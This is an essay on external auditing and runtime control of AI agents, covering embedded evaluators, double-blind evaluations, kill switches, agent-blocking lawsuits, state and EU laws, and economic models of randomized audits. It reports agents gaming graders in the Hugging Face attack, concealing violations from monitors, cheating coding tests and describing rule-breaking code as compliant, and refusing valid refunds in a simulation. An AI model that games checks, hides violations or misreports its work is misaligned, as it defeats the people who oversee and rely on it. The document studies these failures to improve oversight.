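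On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. METR can sample from checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), read transcripts from training and testing, and read the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for that run. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this access is narrower than what METR proposed.

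Even one training run is worth showing to outside assessors. Apollo Research, another assessor with non-public access, argues that a model might start scheming midway through training, then learn to hide it or stop showing visible signs before anyone tests the final version. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that OpenAI's own review found rising rates of complex cheating during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The agreed scope of METR's summer investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

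OpenAI signed with three other assessors on the same day:

- Apollo has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
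- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. Thezvi points out that these assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

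Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other assessors get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

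This looks closer to AAL-2 than anything METR had in the spring, and in some respects it goes beyond that level. The researchers' reports should make it clearer what they can see day to day. The first batch includes an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

### A test that neither side could read

Companies are wary of granting deep access because an assessor might leak their secrets. Assessors also worry about leaks, because any secret test questions they send to a model through the developer's own interface reach the developer. Those questions could end up in the next model's training data, which would make its score on the test unreliable.

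AVERI and Google tried a way round this in the summer of 2026, with the non-profits OpenMined and MLCommons. They describe the method in a joint report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*. AVERI put unused questions from an MLCommons safety test to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The questions dealt with weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The procedure went roughly like this:

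1. One party starts an enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it.
2. Both sides use hardware attestation, as some of the record-keeping prototypes do, to confirm that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. Google then sends in the model's weights and AVERI sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the model answers the questions inside the enclave. AVERI alone decrypts and grades the answers, and the enclave shuts down.

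Google's software for running the model is itself a trade secret, so AVERI can't simply read it to check that it doesn't copy the questions. The design lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI could then approve the code without reading all of it.

The pilot didn't manage this. Gemini relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so people outside Google couldn't inspect or restrict all the code. They also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the result, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup.

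The purpose was to keep the questions from Google, yet AVERI had to trust Google on all three of these points. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them. That is still an improvement on sending the questions through Google's ordinary interface, where an engineer could leak them by accident.

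The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts both evaluations with a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from the chip maker Nvidia that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing time. Legal work and code review took up far more of the effort.

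According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report. The public therefore learned that the method works, but not how the model performed. Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is also generous. It was the cheapest model in its family when Google released it in July 2025, so a year later it probably fell outside AVERI's own definition of frontier AI.

The pilot tested answers to questions, not how an agent behaves. Extending it to the purchasing agent would be hard because the enclave protects secrets by stopping code from sending anything out, and the agent needs to contact a bank and a supplier database. An assessor could put simulated versions of both inside the enclave, but this would be a pre-release test and have all the limits of such tests.

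### How close this comes to real time

METR published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks after its assessment period ended on 16 March. That is quick for an audit, but an agent can make a payment in seconds. The double-blind evaluation was a single exercise. OpenAI's new assessors will mostly read records of past events, though some of those records come from models still in training.

The METR team at Anthropic comes closest to real-time auditing, because its members work in the building and can investigate a problem while it is still happening. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But a bank can't remove those inspectors, and they have the regulator's powers behind them. The published terms don't let METR stop an agent or order a change. For now, outsiders mostly check whether the real-time controls that a company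 runs deserve trust.

### Who opens the door, and who pays

Each of these assessments happened because a company agreed to it. Six large AI companies have promised the White House that they will accept independent evaluations, and an Illinois law will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Until laws like that take effect, an assessor who upsets a company risks losing access, and METR's account of its own caution suggests that this risk matters even when the company doesn't pay the assessor.

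METR relies mainly on donations. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, some of which it plans to spend on investigating incidents. AI companies also give it free access to their models. AVERI took no payment for the double-blind evaluation and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind, whose model it was testing.

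Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit, so Accenture's work couldn't qualify for that level however much Anthropic showed the firm.

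Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. That threshold would be hard to apply here because there are few frontier developers, and even an assessor with four equal clients gets 25% of its fees from each. Brundage has suggested an industry-wide fund, or a rule that companies pay for the auditor but don't choose it. The January paper called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. So far, donations have done more than either idea to keep assessors independent, but donors probably wouldn't pay for yearly audits of a whole industry.

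### From a few developers to thousands of deployers

All these pilots took place at a few very large developers that volunteered. Brundage and colleagues chose to focus on developers because a safer model improves every product built on it, and they explicitly exclude companies that only deploy other people's systems. They still think that deployers in high-risk settings need their own assessments, but that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

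If agents at four leading developers cut corners on hard tasks and hide it, a manufacturer using similar models should expect some of the same behaviour, and insurers could reasonably offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. But the manufacturer's main risks come from its own decisions, such as which tools the agent can call, who can approve a payment and whether anybody reads the log. For example, it could buy a model that had passed an audit at the highest level and then give it the bank password without requiring approval for payments.

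## Laws and technical powers: how outsiders can change what an agent does

Even if an assessor found that the purchasing agent had the bank password and no approval step, the agent would keep paying invoices until someone with the power to stop it did.

Before an agent runs, people can write the rules that a monitor checks its actions against. During the run, they can approve individual actions, refuse the agent service or halt it. Afterwards, they can impose consequences. Developers and deployers hold most of these powers, so outsiders often depend on laws or contracts to make companies use them.

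### Writing the rules

Rules have the widest effect because a monitor applies them to every run. They can also take effect quickly, because some monitors accept a new rule during a run.

Companies usually write the rules. Alamdari and colleagues designed their monitor for rules specified by the "user", by which they mean the company developing the system, an outside developer or an evaluator. Neither the supplier waiting for its money nor the Philadelphia police were users in this sense. The police might well have asked Anthropic to forbid its model to submit forms, but they didn't know about the test that produced the false murder tip.

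Critics of formal rules object that they encode the interests of whoever writes them. For example, the purchasing agent's rule that "every valid invoice is eventually paid" has no deadline, so the manufacturer could pay after three years and still comply, even though the rule sounds fair to suppliers. The manufacturer also defines "valid" inside the labelling function, where the supplier can't see the definition. Putting the rule in logical notation can make these choices look like technical details. Alamdari and colleagues cite research showing that audits rarely involve the people whom a system has harmed.

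But vague rules give the people who write them more freedom than precise ones do. If the manufacturer's only rule were "treat suppliers fairly", nobody could prove a breach. Alamdari and colleagues also cite an argument that auditors need explicit criteria they can verify, rather than general judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe". Anyone who can read the payment formula can see that it has no deadline, and the supplier can then ask for one. The objection is therefore a good reason to show rules to the people they affect rather than leave them informal.

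### When two rules conflict

Suppose the manufacturer's legal department wants to preserve evidence and tells the agent, "never delete a client record". The privacy officer tells it, "carry out every deletion request". For one client's record, the rules are:

`G ¬deleted`

`G (requested → F deleted)`

The agent can keep both rules until the client asks for deletion. After that, every possible continuation breaks one of them.

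As with the ban on paying a supplier who was still owed money, a monitor may leave both rules at "not yet decided" while the client waits. Testing the two rules for contradictions in advance may not help, because a run without any requests satisfies both. The deployer has to add the assumption that a request will arrive, `F requested`, and the test will then show that no run can satisfy all three formulas.

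One repair is to replace the legal department's rule with `G (deleted → already requested)`, which forbids the agent from deleting a record unless the client has already asked. This favours the client. The legal department may have a good reason to object, since the GDPR lets companies keep some records that another law requires or that they need for a legal claim. People can use logic to find the conflict, but they still have to decide whose interest comes first.

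The manufacturer shouldn't make that decision alone, because it may benefit from keeping or losing a record. Legislators and regulators are better placed to set minimum protections for people outside the company. The deployer could then add stricter rules, but not exceptions. For cases the law leaves open, the deployer should name someone in advance to decide and record the reason. The client should be able to challenge the decision. Until that person decides, the agent should hold the request instead of choosing which instruction to break.

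### Approving single actions

The deployer's staff usually approve an agent's actions, but an outside service can also require its own approval. Retail banks already do something similar with payments. They score every transaction for risk as it happens and send a small fraction to people for review, according to Henri Sirkkavaara's comment under *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post about agents on a European Commission forum. A bank could therefore hold the purchasing agent's payment even if the finance manager had approved it.

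Software can pause a payment in milliseconds, but the payment then waits until a reviewer decides. Reviewers also have limited attention, and Remy Wehrung, who argues with Sirkkavaara in the same discussion, warns that they can become desensitised. The post recommends giving them a range with each risk estimate. A payment with an estimated risk of 40% deserves different treatment if the plausible range is 35% to 45% than if it is 15% to 85%.

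Approving actions one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. In the post's example, an agent is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action might look harmless to a reviewer, but the agent could combine them to steal the data and destroy the original. Wehrung asks why anybody gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara replies that attackers use prompt injection to get around decisions made at the design stage, so someone has to check what the agent does with its permissions.

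Wehrung's question should come first, because removing an unnecessary permission means nobody has to monitor it later. But this doesn't solve the problem for the purchasing agent, which needs permission to pay.

### Recognising and refusing an agent

A website or bank can refuse to serve an agent without any help from its developer. The refusal takes effect immediately, provided that the service recognises the agent. It can try to do so in several ways:

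- **A declared name.** Browsers and other programs normally send a short text identifying themselves with each request. An agent can give its own name, or copy the text that an ordinary browser sends.
- **Behaviour and location.** A site can look for unusually fast clicks, or for connections from a data centre instead of a home. These are only clues, and a site that relies on them will sometimes block people.
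- **A signature.** The agent's operator can sign each request, much as some of the record-keeping prototypes sign log entries. This is much harder to fake than a name, but it was rare among the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed.
- **Separate credentials.** A bank can make software use its own interface, and issue credentials that limit what each customer's agent may do. The bank then knows which customer is responsible for a payment.

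A signature only helps a site recognise agents whose operators want to be recognised. If sites use signatures mainly to block agents, operators have a reason to stop signing. A valid signature also doesn't show that the finance manager approved a particular payment.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

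In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from making purchases on Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The two stakeholders' rules conflicted, because shoppers had told the agent to enter accounts that Amazon had told it to stay out of.

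On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law against computer hacking, because users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place on 10 September.

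Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pop-up telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon still managed to block Muse, so a site can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

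Amazon was able to block Muse in an evening, but after 13 months it still has no final judgment against Perplexity. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim may be easier to reconcile with the August ruling, which was about what users did. By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

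A company that refuses an agent also has commercial interests. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at advertisements. Amazon has also become a major investor in OpenAI, which wants to offer shopping through its own chatbot. Refusing agents can protect customers' accounts, but Amazon could also do it to keep out a competitor.

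### Halting a run

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
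3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If somebody orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers write many different programs and change them often. Requests take fewer and more uniform routes through the engines. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. A research program may keep running after a stop, but it gets no more output from the model, so the agent can't choose another action.

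The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't overload the central service. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order to stop.

Finding the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes, it must pause the activity. If OpenAI used all the time these rules allow, an hour could pass before the 35 seconds started. An automatic monitor could order a stop sooner, but Control Room can't recall an email or payment that has already gone out.

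OpenAI also holds this power itself. Its researchers and monitoring systems can trigger a stop, but it has announced no such switch for regulators, assessors or the companies its agents might attack. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how often an intervention was a false alarm. The system covers only research, and OpenAI uses other tools to take down the models it serves to customers.

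The manufacturer could switch off the purchasing agent's software, and the developer could cut off access to the model. The supplier and the bank can do neither, but the bank can freeze the account, which would stop payments even if the agent kept running.

### Consequences afterwards

Courts and regulators can act against a company after its system has caused harm. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to take responsibility for false statements by its chatbot. The chatbot only gave information, but a company that deploys an agent could be held responsible on the same grounds if the agent sends a customer a false promise.

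A court judgment comes long after the agent's run. It can compensate someone or push a company to change its system, but it can't prevent the original harm. The injured person also needs to know what happened and have evidence of it, which the Philadelphia police lacked until Anthropic contacted them.

### Legal duties during a run: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals most directly with what happens while a system is in use. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and for deciding who gets credit.

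Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires their providers, the companies that put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them during use, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

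None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The rules will probably cover a hiring agent but not an agent that only pays invoices.

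The Act also doesn't specify how closely a person must monitor an agent. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that effective oversight requires software to allow each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person, and to record why. On this reading, a dashboard of monthly averages would not be enough.

That is one forum member's interpretation, not the Commission's, and the member's post also promotes an open-source tool for making such decisions. The interpretation fits the purpose of Article 14, since a person can't stop a payment by reading an average. But the member acknowledges that the Act doesn't prescribe a particular technical design. The member also asks whether the bodies that certify high-risk systems will want evidence for each action, session or day, and says that deployers mention this uncertainty more than any other.

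### Legal duties on company procedures: three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop frontier models. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, all three laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Only each state's attorney general can enforce its law, so a supplier or a hacked company can't sue under these laws, though it may have a claim under others.

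California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists these deadlines.

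Illinois's SB 315 adds outside checking, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's summary says a company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

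From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will have to hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor examines whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The company must publish a summary.

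This could catch a developer that promises to monitor its agents and doesn't. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises more.

The law also addresses harms far larger than ordinary mistakes by agents, such as an unapproved payment of $12,400. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

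The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Bad publicity from a failed audit might worry developers more.

### Voluntary commitments: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

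The technical safeguards do concern an agent's conduct. The companies promised to monitor models during training and deployment and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That promise covers the kind of conduct seen in the attack on Hugging Face. But each company decides how to keep it, and the auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended.

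Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits after very different examinations.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

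The table shows how far each measure reaches.

| Measure | Date | Main duties | Does it reach conduct during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs; people able to intervene | Yes, directly |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | No, only company procedures and reports afterwards |
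| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No, only company procedures and reports afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Published framework; incident reports; annual outside audit | Only indirectly, if the audited controls include monitoring |
| White House accord | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal controls; outside auditor; board committee | Indirectly, through controls each company runs for itself |

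The purchasing agent probably falls outside all five, because the manufacturer doesn't develop frontier models and paying invoices isn't a listed high-risk use. The supplier may do better by asking for a contract that includes payment within 30 days, interest on late payments and access to the log entries about its own invoices. The manufacturer would then have a reason to add the missing deadline to its monitor. But unlike Amazon, which can impose its conditions on millions of shoppers, a small maker of steel fittings may have to accept whatever terms its largest customer offers.

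## Economic models and running costs: how much auditing is enough

The manufacturer has to decide how many of the purchasing agent's payments to check, because each check takes money or somebody's time. If it only wanted to find violations, it would have to check nearly every payment, since an auditor who samples 5% of payments has a 5% chance of examining any particular one. But audits can also deter violations. Train passengers buy tickets even though inspectors check few passengers, because the fine is many times the fare.

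### A simple inspection model

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Here is a deliberately simplified version for an agent. Suppose that breaking a rule gains the agent 1 unit under its objective, and that a detected violation costs it 20. The units measure whatever its training rewards, not money. An auditor checks a random share *p* of its actions, and the evidence of a violation survives until the audit with probability *s*. The expected penalty is then 20*ps*, and audits deter the agent if this is at least as large as the gain:

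*p* ≥ 1/(20*s*)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 payments a month and assumes that each check takes five minutes.

| How often evidence survives | Share of payments to audit | Checks a month | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Half the time | 10% | 100 | 8 hours |
| A quarter of the time | 20% | 200 | 17 hours |
| One time in 20 | 100% | 1,000 | 83 hours |

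If evidence survives less than one time in 20, even checking every payment won't deter the agent. Better records therefore substitute for reviewers. A manufacturer that moves its log out of the agent's reach, raising *s* from a quarter to 1, saves about 13 hours of checking a month.

The checks have to be unpredictable. If the auditor looked at every twentieth payment, an agent that worked out the pattern could break the rule on the other nineteen. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for controlling long-lived personal agents, randomises its audits for this reason. It also spreads a fixed budget over different kinds of check. Suppose comparing a payment with the manager's mailbox reveals half of all violations, and comparing it with the bank statement reveals 60%. If the two checks miss violations independently, together they reveal 80% (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). A split invoice could get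 past both checks, so the figure may be lower.

The agent shouldn't choose the sample itself, because it has an interest in the result and may not choose randomly. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studied the second problem, including in a task where models had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. An ordinary random-number generator outside the agent selects the sample better and costs almost nothing.

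Even a well-drawn sample catches repeated violations more reliably than single ones. At a 5% audit rate, an agent that breaks a rule 60 times has a 95% chance of having at least one violation examined, but a single payment that empties the bank account will probably go unexamined. The manufacturer therefore needs every payment that large to be checked.

### When the agent can hide what it did

The simple case treats *s* as fixed, but an agent that can rewrite its command history can lower it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this kind of agent. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one and, if it picks the unauthorised one, how much to hide. The provider, the company that writes the agent's training objective, commits in advance to a lottery over possible evaluators and sets the size of the penalty.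 The agent knows the odds and ranks its options by the objective.

An example with invented numbers shows why more auditing has two effects. Suppose an open violation leaves evidence 80% of the time. Hiding the violation reduces the agent's gain by 1.5 units and lowers the chance of leaving evidence to 30%. The penalty is still 20. One agent gains 2 units from a violation and another gains 3.

| | 10% of actions audited | 20% of actions audited |
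|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| The agent that gains 2 | Violates openly | Keeps the rule |
| The agent that gains 3 | Violates openly | Violates and hides it |
| Chance of catching a violation | 8% | 6% |

Doubling the audits stops the first agent but leads the second to hide its violations, which makes it harder to catch. If each agent has 1,000 opportunities, violations fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and the number caught from 160 to 60. A manager who counted only the catches would overestimate how well the audits had worked. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing increases concealment by agents that keep violating, and that the catch rate can therefore fall. These agents can also do more harm to third parties.

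In the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to find out before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

If the first condition fails, raising the penalty does not help. If the second agent in the example could erase all the evidence for 2.5 units, it would net at least 0.5 units from a violation, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The provider would then have to protect the evidence, make concealment more expensive or reduce what the agent gains from a violation.

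The second condition matters because an agent that knows the draw can behave well whenever an audit is coming. If the agent that gains 1 unit can discover the draw for 0.2 units, it gains 1 in every unaudited run and always avoids the penalty. The provider then has to audit at least 80% of runs to make this unprofitable, even with a penalty of 2,000. Gans and Holden conclude that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable to this kind of snooping. A provider should therefore make the draw after the agent has acted.

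The provider can also vary the evaluator, for example by sometimes grading only the answer and sometimes the method, and train the agent to avoid risking a low score. This can deter a cheat that, counting the effort of hiding it, does worse than honest work under at least one evaluator. It also tends to make agents hide more of what they do, and agents with equal scores may still differ in how well they do the real task.

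### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no permitted solution. The purchasing agent might have to pay an invoice today while the only person who can approve it is on a plane. If a completed payment earns 1 unit, stopping earns nothing, and getting caught only cancels the reward, then an unauthorised attempt with no other penalty has a higher expected reward than stopping, unless detection is certain and both earn nothing.

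If the agent would get caught cheating half the time, cheating is worth 0.5 on average, so a credit of more than 0.5 for stopping and reporting the problem makes stopping the better choice. The credit must also be lower than the reward for solving the task properly, or the agent will stop when it could have finished.

Gans and Holden use this to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents expected to be disqualified if they were caught, but they could lose no more than the credit for the task, and those that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. The published description of the test implied a check on whether they had used the intended software flaw, so they expected one and looked for ways to defeat it, but OpenAI's grader made no such check. The evidence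 of the main violation survived their attempts to alter it, so on this analysis the weak points were the size of the penalty and a grader fixed in advance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit.

A provider that wants agents to confess breaches should treat confession leniently, but leniency weakens the deterrent against breaching in the first place. Gans and Holden find that a separate, larger penalty for continuing after a breach can solve this problem, if the agent has to give up enough to continue without leaving evidence.

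### Do agents respond to the threat of an audit?

A vending-machine experiment by Harvard economists suggests that agents respond to some incentives. *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes how Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung told 20 commercial models to each run a simulated business for a year and maximise profit. Agents refused valid refunds and fixed prices with rivals, although nobody had told them to break rules or forbidden it. When the researchers charged agents for the text they generated, the agents used less of it to weigh refund decisions.

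*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) comes closer to measuring deterrence, using programming tasks on which agents could cheat to pass the tests. A warning that somebody might review the work deterred only one of the models in the pre-planned experiment, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The agents' own reports were poor evidence, since 22% of them described rule-breaking code as compliant.

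This result doesn't refute Gans and Holden, because a sentence in a prompt differs from a penalty in training, and they warn that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions. The result should still worry a deployer who plans to rely on threats. The manufacturer buys its model from someone else, so it can't set the training penalty. It should first state its rules clearly, which costs less than any audit, and use random checks mainly to find out how often the agent ignores them.

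### Alerts that overwhelm the reviewers

A regulator faces a similar problem with companies, which can alter a forbidden practice after each penalty. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a firm that, once caught, can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning indefinitely.

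In this model, AI monitoring can end the firm's endless redesigning, but only if the regulator invests enough. A smaller investment may produce more cases for the regulator without reducing the total harm. If the firm also uses AI, redesigning gets cheaper and the regulator has to spend more to end it.

False alarms matter most when people have to review every alert. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are violations, and reviewers can check 50 alerts a day. A sensitive monitor catches nine violations but raises 200 false alarms, so the reviewers check about a quarter of the alerts and find roughly two violations. A less sensitive monitor catches seven violations and raises 40 false alarms, so the reviewers can check all 47 alerts and find all seven. Jin and colleagues conclude that, when reviewers are the bottleneck, the false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively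 the regulator monitors.

All these results are predictions from models. Market Business News notes this about Gans and Holden's paper, which contains no new experiment and no measured failure rate. To test their prediction, a provider could randomly assign different audit rates to comparable groups of agents and count violations using a source the agents can't alter, such as the bank's own records. Counting only the violations that auditors catch wouldn't be enough, because the prediction is about the ones they miss. The provider could also vary the training penalty and the credit for stopping on impossible tasks. Testing Jin and colleagues' model would require comparing alerts, backlogs, repeat violations in altered form, and harm before and after a regulator expanded its monitoring.

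### Computing costs: from 23% to 1%

The best-known measurement of how much computing auditing requires comes from Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models. The first version checked every user message and reply for dangerous material, and could stop a reply partway through. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

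Anthropic then added a cheaper first check called a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe runs on all traffic and calls the larger classifier only when something looks suspicious. Suppose the probe adds 0.5% to the cost and sends 2% of the traffic to the larger classifier, which would add 23.7% if it ran on everything. The total added cost is then 0.5% plus 2% of 23.7%, or about 1%. The 0.5% and 2% are invented, but Anthropic also estimates about 1% for its traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

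The cheaper system doesn't seem to perform worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the method, found that the combination resisted attacks better than a small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. One reason for the better resistance is that the probe picks up different signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, similarly found that a probe backed by a language model performed almost as well as the language model alone, with little more computation than the probe requires.

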